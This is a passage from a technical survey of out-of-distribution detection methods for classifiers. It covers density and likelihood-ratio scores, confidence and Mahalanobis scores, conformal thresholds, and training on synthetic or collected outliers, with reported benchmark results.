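P(ID | x) = p_in(x) / [p_in(x) + λ], where λ = π/(1 − π).

This probability increases with p_in(x) for any λ. With λ = 1, densities of 0.5, 2 and 8 become probabilities of 33%, 67% and 89%, so the order is preserved. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that two scores have the same AUROC for every pair of ID and OOD distributions if and only if one is a strictly increasing function of the other, in which case they also have the same FPR95. A perfect density model is therefore as good at detection as a perfect classifier that separates ID data from noise.

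A classifier can learn to tell pictures of cats from random static without learning anything about pictures of other animals. Bitterwolf and colleagues give this as a reason why density scores do poorly on images.

### Higher likelihood for unfamiliar images

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) showed how badly density scores can fail. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues at DeepMind used Glow, a model that computes an exact density by passing an image through an invertible transformation. They trained it on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), then gave it images from SVHN (photographed house numbers).

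The likelihoods are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ of the density divided by the number of values in the image, so lower figures mean higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits, and SVHN images, which show house numbers, averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore gave a typical SVHN image a density about 10^994 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image, even though it had trained on CIFAR-10.

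The whole range of SVHN likelihoods lay above that of CIFAR-10, so a few odd images did not cause this. Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way, and a Glow model trained on pictures of clothing assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits. The effect is not symmetric, since a model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. It also persisted throughout training, so stopping early would not have avoided it. Nalisnick and colleagues at first suspected the part of Glow's density that accounts for how its transformation stretches space, but the problem remained when they trained a version in which this part is the same for every image.

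*Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports AUROCs for Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 8.3% for SVHN and 2.4% for images of a single colour, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It was 100% for uniform noise, the one case for which a density score is optimal.

### Density and volume

The probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume, and in high dimensions volumes differ enormously. A region can therefore have a low density even if the model has seen many examples from it, which makes the result less paradoxical than it seems.

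A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, about 10^667 times the density at a typical sample. Yet about 99.9% of samples lie between 53 and 58 units from the origin, because there is so little volume near the centre. An input at the origin would therefore have the highest possible density but be unlike anything in the training set.

Zhang and Wischik argue that the house numbers are a case of this. If ID data follow N(0,1) and OOD data follow N(0, ε²) with ε below 1, the expected log density under the ID model is

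−½ log 2π − ½ for ID data, and −½ log 2π − ε²/2 for OOD data,

which is higher. (They print the constant without its minus sign, which does not affect the comparison.) In one dimension the two sets of scores overlap, but in 3,072 independent dimensions the differences add up. With ε = 0.5, the squared distance from the origin is about 3,072 for ID inputs, give or take 78, and about 768 for OOD inputs, give or take 20. The density score then separates the two perfectly and in the wrong order. Nalisnick and colleagues had offered a similar explanation for SVHN, whose images have roughly the same mean as those of CIFAR-10 but a smaller variance.

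One fix is to flag inputs whose density is either unusually high or unusually low. This tests whether an input is typical, and it would work perfectly in the example. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) applied this test to batches of images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image SVHN batches, while flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. But every image in a batch has to come from the same source, and live traffic is seldom sorted that way. The test also misses OOD inputs with ordinary densities. Images from CIFAR-100, which has the same style as CIFAR-10 but different classes, are among its difficult cases.

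### The choice of coordinates

Even a perfect density model in one dimension has a problem that is unrelated to volume. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that density depends on how we choose to write the input down. If z = f(x) is an invertible change of coordinates, then in one dimension

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|.

The density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f pushes them together.

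Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. The density is 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9, so 0.1 is more suspicious under a density score. The table shows how the densities change if the developer records x² or x⁴ instead of x.

| Recorded value | Density of the input x = 0.1 | Density of the input x = 0.9 | More suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| x² | 1 | 1 | Neither |
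| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 | 0.9 |

All three records contain the same information, because anyone can recover x from x² or x⁴. The squared version is uniform, so its density can't rank the inputs. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can give the inputs almost any densities. They also show that in two or more dimensions, a developer can swap the densities of two chosen points without changing the overall distribution. Mapping the data to a well-understood distribution, such as a normal one, therefore doesn't solve the problem.

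They give an example with coloured pixels, each described by three numbers. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, spread over a cube with sides of 10. About one in a thousand is white, and the white pixels all fall in a cube with sides of 1, which has a thousandth of the volume. White and black pixels therefore have the same density, and a density score finds nothing strange about a white pixel in a black picture. (The paper gives the share of white pixels as 1001⁻³, but its argument requires 1/1001.)

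A change of coordinates does not affect the likelihood ratio, because it divides p_out and p_in by the same factor. A density score can change, because it implicitly assumes that OOD data is uniform in the chosen coordinates. Noise spread evenly over x⁴ has density 4x³ in terms of x, so a developer who switches from x to x⁴ replaces one assumed OOD distribution with another. Few developers choose coordinates with this in mind, since cameras, compression formats and resizing determine them first.

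Digital images are discrete, and probabilities of discrete values do not change when we relabel the values. Le Lan and Dinh accept this but note that somebody still has to decide which inputs count as the same, for instance when choosing how to split text into tokens, and that this choice affects the probabilities in a similar way.

### Stand-ins for the missing distribution

Several researchers responded to the house-number result with corrections to the density score. Zhang and Wischik show that many of these corrections divide p_in(x) by a second density that stands in for p_out, and differ only in where that density comes from.

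One group of researchers suspected that backgrounds dominate the likelihood of an image. They fitted a second model to randomly altered training images, hoping that the alterations would destroy the objects but keep the background statistics. If an image's density is the product of an object part and a background part, and both models give the background the same density, the background cancels in the ratio of the two models' densities, leaving only the object part. The second model then stands in for p_out as a distribution of familiar backgrounds without familiar objects.

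Another correction uses a model that processes only a small patch of the image at a time. This local model learns edges and textures, which familiar and unfamiliar photographs share. Dividing the full model's density by the local model's density leaves a score that reflects the larger structure. The stand-in for outlier data is then a set of images with realistic textures arranged incorrectly.

Serrà and colleagues use a file compressor. They had noticed that generative models give simple images high likelihoods, and tested this by averaging random noise over larger and larger blocks, which raised the likelihood step by step. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and compressed size was stronger than −0.9. Their score is

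S(x) = −log₂ p_in(x) − L(x),

where L(x) is the compressed length in bits. A compressor that needs L bits for an image implicitly gives it a probability of 2^(−L), so S is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio in which the compressor plays the part of p_out. An image is suspicious if a general-purpose compressor describes it more briefly than the model trained on ID data does. The table gives AUROC for two models trained on CIFAR-10, before and after the correction.

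| OOD images | Glow, density | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, density | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 2.4% | 100% | 0.6% | 100% |
| SVHN | 8.3% | 95.0% | 8.3% | 92.9% |
| Traffic signs | 60.9% | 93.1% | 59.9% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 73.6% | 52.6% | 53.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 66.3% | 71.6% | 64.2% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 56.4% | 61.8% | 50.6% | 51.4% |

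The correction works very well when OOD images are simpler than ID ones and much less well when they are ordinary photographs of other things. Even the 73.6% for CIFAR-100 overstates its performance, because part of that score comes from telling training images from new ones. Serrà and colleagues compared OOD images with the training images, and in the same comparison new images from CIFAR-10 itself scored 61.8%, where a perfect detector of OOD data would score 50%.

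Zhang and Wischik object to calling these methods fixes for a broken density score, because they regard density as the special case in which the stand-in for the OOD distribution is constant. They leave open which stand-ins work against many different OOD distributions.

### Confidence and distance scores

Most detectors for classifiers use what the classifier has already learned instead of modeling the density of inputs. One such detector flags inputs with a low maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the classifier's confidence in its chosen class. The network's last layer produces a number, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities e^(z_c)/Σ e^(z_k). With two classes and logits of 5 and 0, the MSP is 99.3%.

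Zhang and Wischik work out the stand-in for a close relative of this score, the entropy H(x) of the predicted probabilities, which is high when the classifier is undecided. Flagging high entropy is optimal if

p_out(x) ∝ e^(H(x)) p_in(x).

With ten classes, e^H ranges from 1 to 10, so the assumed OOD data are ID data in which the most ambiguous inputs are overrepresented by up to a factor of ten. Any other increasing function of the entropy could replace e^H, but OOD inputs would still have to become more common relative to ID inputs as the classifier becomes less certain. This assumption fits blurred digits reasonably well, but not a picture of an aeroplane that happens to have the features a classifier uses to tell cats from dogs.

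Distance scores use the features, the vector of numbers h(x) that the network computes just before its last layer. The Mahalanobis method calculates the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary within classes. The OOD score is the squared distance to the nearest class,

min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

The matrix scales the distance by the normal variation in each direction. If features vary with a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a shift of 2 units is one standard deviation in the first direction and four in the second.

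If each class has normally distributed features with the same covariance, this score is, up to constants, the negative log density of the nearest class. The earlier equivalence then applies in feature space, where the method assumes that OOD features are spread evenly. Nearest-neighbour scores drop the assumption about class shape and measure the distance r from h(x) to the kth closest training example. A rough density estimate in d dimensions is proportional to 1/r^d, so these scores also rank inputs by estimated density. Both scores require OOD inputs to land away from ID inputs in feature space, but classifier training does not ensure this.

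### Do these scores answer the right question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no adjustment can repair such scores. A confidence score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose, and a distance score measures whether the input's features are unusual. Neither measures whether the input came from another distribution, and a classifier trained only to separate known classes does not need to learn the difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs.

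A network trained on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 classified them with 95% accuracy. When it was shown dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%. A network trained to tell cats from dogs can do so easily, but this one only had to tell cats from vehicles.

Li and colleagues looked for the source of the errors in larger networks trained on ImageNet. For each network, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that sees both ID and OOD features, and treated the examples it could not separate as errors that no score based on those features can avoid. They also restricted the Mahalanobis method to the feature directions that worked best on each OOD dataset. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the directions that helped with one OOD dataset hurt performance on others,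 so a developer who doesn't know the OOD data can't choose among them.

Confidence scores were unreliable for both ID and OOD images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, which lowers a classifier's confidence even though the photographs are plainly ID. Confidence scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. Classifiers also gave OOD pictures of striped textures the same confidence as ID images. Across 14 networks, the average FPR95 of the confidence scores was above 60%.

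Larger models reduced the errors slowly. Even with the largest model, pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle had more than 5% unavoidable error on the hardest OOD set, and the best detector did much worse than the oracle. Neither combining confidence with distance nor modelling uncertainty in a classifier's parameters gave a consistent gain. Parameter uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate, whether or not OOD inputs exist.

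Better density models don't reliably help either. Li and colleagues give an example with ID data from N(0,1), OOD data from N(2,1) and a model N(μ,1) with an adjustable mean. With the correct value, μ = 0, the density score has an AUROC of 85.5%. As μ moves towards minus infinity, the model fits the ID data worse, but the AUROC rises to 92.1%, the best possible for these two distributions. This is because the wrong model gives larger inputs lower density, and the OOD inputs tend to be larger. They saw a similar effect on ImageNet features, where replacing the fitted covariance with a cruder one steadily improved detection.

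The experiments support the narrower claim that these scores have blind spots that ID data cannot reveal, but some of the stronger wording goes too far. The oracle is linear, and a curved boundary might separate features that it could not, so the "unavoidable" error may be smaller than it appears. One of the language tests treats SNLI as OOD for a model trained on Multi-NLI, though both datasets test whether one sentence follows from another and use the same three labels. A developer would usually want the model to classify such inputs, and Li and colleagues themselves say that developers often need generalisation more than detection.

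Another difficulty is that they want detectors to answer a question whose answer depends on which other distribution is meant. Their oracle performs well because it has this information, so the gap between oracle and detector measures how much knowing P_out helps. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) interprets the gap in much the same way and reports a similar one on other data. It also notes that benchmarks can exaggerate detectors' failure. In one benchmark, the OOD test set included a class from the training data, and removing that class raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

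### Which score suits which network

The best score varies with the features and with the kind of shift, as we would expect if each score assumes a different P_out. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on networks trained on four small image collections, and grouped the OOD datasets as near, middle or far from the ID data.

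For a convolutional network trained from scratch, scores based on logits did best on near OOD data, and scores based on the geometry of the features did relatively better as the shift grew. For a pretrained vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), most of the best scores measured how poorly the features could be reconstructed from a few main directions of variation. An earlier comparison tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network that differed only in their training, and found that no detector was best for all of them.

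Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to choose detectors for a network without OOD data for that network. They predicted a shortlist of good scores from eight measurements of how tightly the network's features cluster by class. They derived the prediction rule from one convolutional architecture and tested it on another. The table shows how far the best score on each shortlist fell short of the best of all 22, in the units of their ranking measure (lower is better).

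| OOD data | Best single score for every network | Random shortlist of the same size | Predicted shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| Middle | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Far | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 |

They emphasise an improvement of 55% to 80% over the best single score. But each shortlist contains about eight scores, and these figures count only the best one, which a developer without OOD data could not identify. The improvement over random shortlists of the same size is 36% to 65%. Random shortlists did about as well as predicted ones on ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers. The rule also depends indirectly on OOD data, because it learned which scores are good from tests of other networks on OOD datasets.

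### Bounding false alarms with ID data

Whatever score the developer chooses, ID data can set its threshold with a guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a method that needs only a set of ID inputs held back from training, the calibration set. If higher scores indicate OOD inputs and there are n calibration scores s₁, …, s_n, the conformal p-value of a new input x is

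p(x) = (1 + the number of s_i at or above s(x)) / (n + 1).

If x is an ID input, its score and the n calibration scores all come from the same distribution, so x's score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in their ranking. The probability that p(x) is at most t is therefore at most t. This holds regardless of the shape of the ID distribution or the quality of the score.

With 999 calibration scores, the denominator is 1,000. To flag at most 5% of ID inputs, the developer flags x when p(x) is at most 0.05, meaning no more than 49 calibration scores are at or above s(x). The detector therefore flags any input that scores above the 50th highest calibration score. With fewer calibration scores, the possible p-values are farther apart. With 18, the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, or 5.3%, so a detector with a 5% limit would never flag anything.

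The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, but a developer has only one. For continuous scores, if the threshold is the 50th highest of 999 calibration scores, the false-alarm rate follows a beta distribution with a mean of 5% and lies between about 3.7% and 6.4% in 95% of cases. Nearly half of developers using this threshold would exceed 5%, usually by a little. Bates and colleagues therefore construct stricter p-values that hold for all thresholds at once with a chosen confidence. For one threshold fixed in advance, a binomial calculation is enough. A developer who uses the 39th highest score instead of the 50th can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

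ID data can also limit the expected share of false flags. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the expected share of ID inputs among those flagged is at most α, again on average over calibration sets, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration scores. With 1,000 inputs, α at 10% and 999 calibration scores, the procedure flags either no inputs or at least ten.

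Both guarantees hold only if ID inputs in deployment still follow the calibration distribution. If customers start to phrase familiar requests differently, false alarms can exceed the limit.

The miss rate has no such guarantee. For ID data from N(0,1), a density score with a 5% false-alarm rate detects about 98% of OOD inputs from N(4,1) but almost none from the tight cluster around zero. The calibration scores are the same in both cases. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann et al., 2026) extends an earlier proof that for almost any single score, there are OOD distributions it cannot detect at all. The proof shifts probability between inputs with the same score, which changes the input distribution but not the score distribution.

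In the normal example, the density score depends on the size of x but not its sign. If every OOD input is positive but otherwise follows the ID distribution, its scores have the same distribution as ID scores, so the detector flags only 5% of these inputs, the same share as for ID data. Jaziri and colleagues propose combining many measurements of each input, which would catch this case if one of them recorded the sign. The developer still has to choose the measurements before seeing the OOD data, and the detector could still miss OOD inputs that differ from ID data only in information that all the measurements discard.

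## Training on artificial outliers

A developer who cannot collect OOD data can generate some and train the detector to reject it. An ideal detector would then learn the likelihood ratio for the generator's distribution, so the central question about any such method is which distribution it generates.

### Virtual outlier synthesis

*VOS*, short for virtual outlier synthesis (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022), generates outliers as feature vectors instead of whole images, because a network has far fewer features than an image has pixels. During training, it stores the features of 1,000 recent examples of each class and fits a normal distribution to each class, with its own mean and a covariance matrix shared by all classes. It then draws 10,000 vectors from each distribution and keeps the least likely one as an outlier.

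An extra term in the training loss teaches the network to separate these outliers from ID features by their energy,

E = −log Σ e^(f_k),

where f_k is the logit for class k. Logits of 5 and 0 give an energy of about −5.0, and logits of 0 and 0 give about −0.7, so a confident prediction has low energy. Training pushes the energy of ID features down and that of the outliers up.

For example, suppose a network has two features, and class A has its mean at (0, 0) and class B at (6, 0). Within each class, the features are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that a draw from class A lies more than d from its mean is e^(−d²/2). The farthest of 10,000 draws is usually about 4.4 from the mean, and nine times out of ten it is between 4.0 and 4.9. It can lie in any direction, so over many training steps the outliers form a ring around the class.

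If F(d) is the probability that a draw lies within d of the mean, the likelihood ratio of these outliers to class A is

N F(d)^(N−1), with N = 10,000.

The ratio is almost zero near the mean, reaches 1 at about 3.7 units and approaches 10,000 farther out. Because the ratio always rises with distance, an ideal detector trained on these outliers would rank inputs by their distance from the class mean. The Mahalanobis score gives the same ranking without training on outliers. The formula holds in any number of dimensions if d is the Mahalanobis distance.

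With several classes, VOS can generate harmful outliers because it checks each draw only against the class it came from. In the example, about 7% of class A's outliers land within 2 units of class B's mean, a region that contains 86% of class B. This overlap is rarer with many features, since a random direction seldom points toward another class, but the outliers then lie close to their own class. With 1,000 independent features, a typical class member is 31.6 units from the mean, and the least likely of 10,000 draws is only about 9% farther away.

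The energy score also can't enclose a class. Class B's outliers include points near (1.6, 0) and (10.4, 0), with the class mean halfway between them. The logits are linear in the features, so Σ e^(f_k) is a convex function, and its value at the midpoint cannot exceed the average of its values at the two ends. If both outliers have high enough energy to be OOD, so does the class mean. VOS passes the energy through a small additional network, but the energy is that network's only input, so it can't separate two inputs with the same energy. Any benefit therefore depends on how training rearranges the features, which the ring alone does not determine.

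Du and colleagues nevertheless found that training on artificial outliers helped. They trained an object detector on the 20 kinds of object in the PASCAL VOC dataset and tested it on COCO images that contained none of them. The table compares their method, VOS, with other sources of outliers.

| Outliers used in training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None, energy score only | 83.7% |
| Blended pixels of ID objects | 61.2% to 64.0% |
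| ID features with added noise | 66.7% to 68.0% |
| Images from an adversarial network | 83.7% |
| Gaussian noise as features | 86.0% |
| VOS | 88.7% |
| Real photographs from a third collection | 90.2% |

Training with plain Gaussian noise as the outliers gave nearly half of VOS's improvement over the energy score, so much of the benefit did not require outliers fitted to the classes. Training with noise added to ID features worked much less well, probably because many of the resulting vectors were still ordinary ID features.

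### Dropping the normal distribution

Features need not follow a normal distribution, and *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method, NPOS, that doesn't assume they do. NPOS defines the OOD distribution as the part of the ID distribution with density below a threshold β, rescaled so that its total probability is 1. If 5% of ID data fall below β, the OOD-to-ID likelihood ratio is 20 below the threshold and zero above it. The ideal detector for this OOD distribution is therefore a threshold on ID density.

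To generate outliers, Tao and colleagues select the training examples with the highest nearest-neighbour scores. They add random noise to each selected example several times and keep the version farthest from the training data. A small network then learns to separate the kept vectors from in-distribution features. At test time, they score each input by how clearly its features match one class more than the others. This score doesn't use the small network, so the outliers can help only by changing the features during training.

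The selection step can fail. *OVOR* (2024), a paper on adding classes to a model over time, warns that NPOS can produce outliers that lie among the training examples. Tao and colleagues also found that too much noise made detection worse, which they attribute to overlap with ID data.

"Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis" (NPOS) fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, on 100 ImageNet classes and tested it on four collections of other images. NPOS had an average FPR95 of 5.8%, compared with 19.2% for VOS. Part of this gap came from NPOS's classification loss, which packs each class more tightly. VOS reached 15.1% with the same loss, and NPOS rose to 17.9% without it.

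The advantage was much smaller with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. NPOS had an average AUROC of 91.2%, the same as VOS with the tighter loss, while a nearest-neighbour score without artificial outliers had 91.0%. NPOS had a lower average FPR95 than VOS (37.9% compared with 41.3%) but did worse on both collections of scenes.

### Images at the boundary

An earlier method generates images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) trains a classifier alongside these two networks. The generator's loss falls when the discriminator classifies its images as ID data, and also when the classifier spreads its probability evenly across the classes. Images from the middle of a class meet only the first condition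 and random static may meet only the second, so the compromise is to generate images at the low-density edge of the ID data. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) points out that a weight in the loss controls how close the images are to the ID data.

On a mixture of two normal distributions, an ordinary GAN covered the dense centres and the modified one covered the edges. The method also did better than training on some real OOD datasets, but GANs can be unstable. Du and colleagues tested this approach on CIFAR-10 and got an FPR95 of 37% with one network and 84% with another, compared with 33% and 27% for the plain energy score.

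Diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, produce more realistic outliers. *Dream the Impossible* (2023) introduced Dream-OOD, which learns to place image features in the same space as the text that guides a diffusion model. It then samples low-likelihood points around each class, much as NPOS does, and turns them into images. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) also uses this approach to generate extra ID training images from points inside a class.

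VOS and NPOS compute their outliers entirely from features of ID data, whereas images generated by a diffusion model can contain objects and scenes that the ID data lack, because the model has learned from a large collection of other pictures. The developer is therefore using outside data indirectly, and the generator's training set and prompts determine which kinds of OOD input appear.

### Artificial text

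Developers can make unsupported requests by changing the words that carry the intent of supported ones, such as turning "freeze my card" into "freeze my soup". Lang and colleagues describe several ways to do this. One adapts an adversarial attack that uses the classifier's gradients to choose which words to swap, another masks, one after another, words associated with the ID classes, and a third uses a pretrained language model to rewrite ID examples.

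Such small edits work better for text than for images because text is made of discrete units. Replacing one word can change what a request means while keeping the sentence fluent and in the same style. Turning a photograph of a cat into one of a fox requires changing thousands of pixels together. A slight change to one pixel leaves the subject the same, and random changes to all of them produce static. Lang and colleagues conclude that edited text can make high-quality outliers if it is filtered carefully, while adding noise to pixels has had limited success. Filtering is necessary because some edits leave the intent unchanged or produce another supported request, such as "freeze my account".

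Edited requests represent near OOD data because they share most of their words with supported requests. They are less likely to represent inputs such as questions about sports teams, which may share no wording with supported requests.

Mixing features avoids editing words. If h₁ and h₂ are the features of requests from two different classes, the artificial outlier is

λh₁ + (1 − λ)h₂, with λ between 0 and 1.

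In the two-dimensional example, mixing the two class means equally gives the point (3, 0), three standard deviations from each. Lang and colleagues call the results of this simple method promising, but the method places outliers only between known classes. If a third class were centred at (3, 0), that point would be an ordinary ID input.

Lang and colleagues suggest that a large language model could supply diverse, high-quality training data by writing unsupported requests from scratch. The developer's prompts would shape these outliers, just as the topics given to crowd workers shaped the unsupported requests in CLINC150. A model asked for things a finance assistant can't do may also repeat obvious examples and omit requests that real customers make.

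### Recent results

*Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ye, Sun et al., 2025) takes its outliers from the backgrounds of ID images. A convolutional network computes a separate feature vector for each part of an image, then averages these vectors. If the classifier gives the image's true class a very low probability for one part, the method treats that part as background, such as the branch behind a bird. Fine-tuning then shrinks the feature vectors of these parts so that background alone no longer produces a confident prediction.

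The table shows their average FPR95 on three ID datasets, including their own tests of VOS and NPOS.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no outliers | 26.7% | 69.4% | 59.9% |
| VOS | 27.0% | 80.5% | 57.9% |
| NPOS | 18.7% | 45.8% | 36.1% |
| Background features, energy score | 15.8% | 35.2% | 33.4% |

VOS was no better than the energy score on CIFAR-10 and clearly worse on CIFAR-100. Ye and colleagues may have tuned their own method more carefully than its rivals, but the results suggest that the benefit of VOS depends heavily on the network and data. Pretraining also has a large effect. On ImageNet-100, NPOS had an FPR95 of 36.1% in Ye and colleagues' tests with a standard ResNet-50, compared with 5.8% when Tao and colleagues used CLIP.

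The background method assumes that OOD images share scenery with ID images. It did best on two collections of scenes, where this assumption is plausible. On close-up pictures of textures, its FPR95 was 30%, compared with 8% for a method trained only on ID data.

*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents SynOOD, a method for generating near OOD data. A model that describes images lists everything in an ID photograph except its main subject. For a photograph of a panda, the list might be bamboo, a tourist, a leaf and a railing. A diffusion model redraws the picture from this list, and SynOOD uses the gradient of an energy score to adjust the result over three rounds until the surroundings replace the panda.

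They fine-tuned CLIP on about 50,000 of these images. They started from NegLabel, a detector that checks whether an image matches the names of ID classes better than thousands of other words. With ImageNet as ID data, average FPR95 fell from 25.4% to 14.3%. It fell only to 21.9% when they instead used images generated directly from the other words, so placing images near the boundary helped. But the best earlier detector in their comparison had an FPR95 of 17.5%, so the gain over existing work was about 3 percentage points.

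The improvement was also uneven. FPR95 fell from 36% to 12% on one collection of scenes and from 44% to 23% on textures, but barely changed on the other two collections. A separate test on the OpenOOD benchmark divides the results into near and far OOD data:

| Detector | Near AUROC | Near FPR95 | Far AUROC | Far FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 75.5% | 74.7% | 94.3% | 25.7% |
| SynOOD | 77.6% | 71.7% | 96.2% | 17.1% |

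AUROC rose by about 2 points on both near and far OOD data, but the share of OOD images wrongly accepted fell by a third for far OOD data and by only 4% for near OOD data. Four detectors trained on all of ImageNet had near-OOD AUROCs between 79% and 82%, higher than SynOOD's. SynOOD is probably weaker on near OOD data because replacing a panda with bamboo, for example, teaches the detector to reject scenery, while the difficult near OOD images show animals or objects that closely resemble known classes. Some artificial outliers also have doubtful labels. In one example, the method separated a cheeseburger into its ingredients, but a developer might still want a classifier to recognise the image.

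Researchers extended the approach to new tasks and new ways of placing outliers in 2026. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) paint unfamiliar objects into images and check the results with a detector that recognises objects from text descriptions. They then train an ordinary object detector with an extra class for OOD objects. Its average precision, a combined measure of finding objects and locating them accurately, was 57.6%, 29.4% and 39.2% on three street-scene datasets, compared with 48.5%, 22.7% and 22.7% for the strongest comparable detector. An extra class had worked badly with VOS, raising FPR95 on COCO from 48% to 65%, so realistic objects may suit this design better than synthetic features.

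*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) places synthetic features along directions in which ID features vary little. This makes sense if real OOD inputs depart from the ID data in those directions. But Li, Lu and colleagues found with the Mahalanobis score that directions that help detect one OOD dataset can make another harder to detect.

### When a tight boundary is enough

The generator and the ID features determine where artificial outliers lie, which may be far from the inputs that arrive in use. One argument for boundary samples is that a detector doesn't need to know where OOD inputs will fall if it rejects everything outside the known classes. *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (2018) describes the intuition behind the GAN method in this way, saying that a network that learns to be uncertain just outside the known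 classes should also be uncertain about all other OOD inputs.

For this to work, the features of OOD inputs must fall outside those of the known classes. In Li, Lu and colleagues' experiment, the features of the OOD dogs overlapped with those of the known cats, so a tighter boundary around the cats would leave most of the dogs inside or exclude many of the cats. Training on outliers could help here only if it made the network learn features that separate the two animals, and synthetic vectors around the existing cat features contain no information about dogs. A generated picture of a dog would contain that information, but a developer has to think of dogs or use a generator that happens to produce them.

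The boundary must also cover every direction from which OOD inputs might come. With 1,000 features, two random directions are almost at right angles, so an outlier in one direction provides little direct evidence about another. The detector has to generalise between them, and its training loss does not measure how well it does this.

Finally, the detector must also reject inputs beyond the artificial outliers, which the energy score does not ensure. Because the logits are linear in the features, moving far enough in a direction that raises any class's logit makes the energy fall without limit, so an input well outside the ring can score as more clearly ID than any training example. A developer can test for this by generating more distant points, but generated points cannot show whether real OOD inputs will have features outside the boundary.

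## Training on collected outliers

Instead of using a generator, a developer can train on real photographs or text from other collections. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced outlier exposure in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, hoping that a model trained on a large and varied collection would also detect kinds of outlier missing from it.

### The loss and its uniform target

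A classifier with K classes gives each input x a set of probabilities f₁(x), …, f_K(x). Outlier exposure trains it to minimise

E_in[−log f_y(x)] + λ E_aux[H(U, f(x))].

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, averaged over ID data, where y is the correct class. The second is an average over the auxiliary outliers of

H(U, f(x)) = −(1/K) Σ log f_k(x),

the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution U and the classifier's output. It is lowest when every class gets a probability of 1/K. With ten classes, an outlier that gets 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others adds 4.15 to the average, while one that gets 10% for every class adds 2.30. The weight λ controls how much the outliers count. After training, the detector flags inputs with a low maximum softmax probability (MSP), as it would without outliers.

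Hendrycks and colleagues usually started from a finished classifier and trained it a little further, for ten passes over the data with images and two with text. For small images, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web photographs. For larger images they used ImageNet's full set of about 22,000 classes, and for text they used Wikipedia sentences. They removed images that also appeared in the CIFAR datasets or the standard 1,000-class ImageNet, to keep the training outliers separate from the test outliers. The table gives average AUROC over several OOD test sets. (Their FPR95 treats OOD as the positive class, so it is not comparable with most figures in this field.)

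| ID data | MSP | MSP after outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| Questions (TREC) | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| Film reviews (SST) | 61.6% | 89.3% |

The training outliers did not have to resemble the test outliers. For example, a house-number classifier trained with ordinary photographs as outliers became better at rejecting street-sign letters and emojis.

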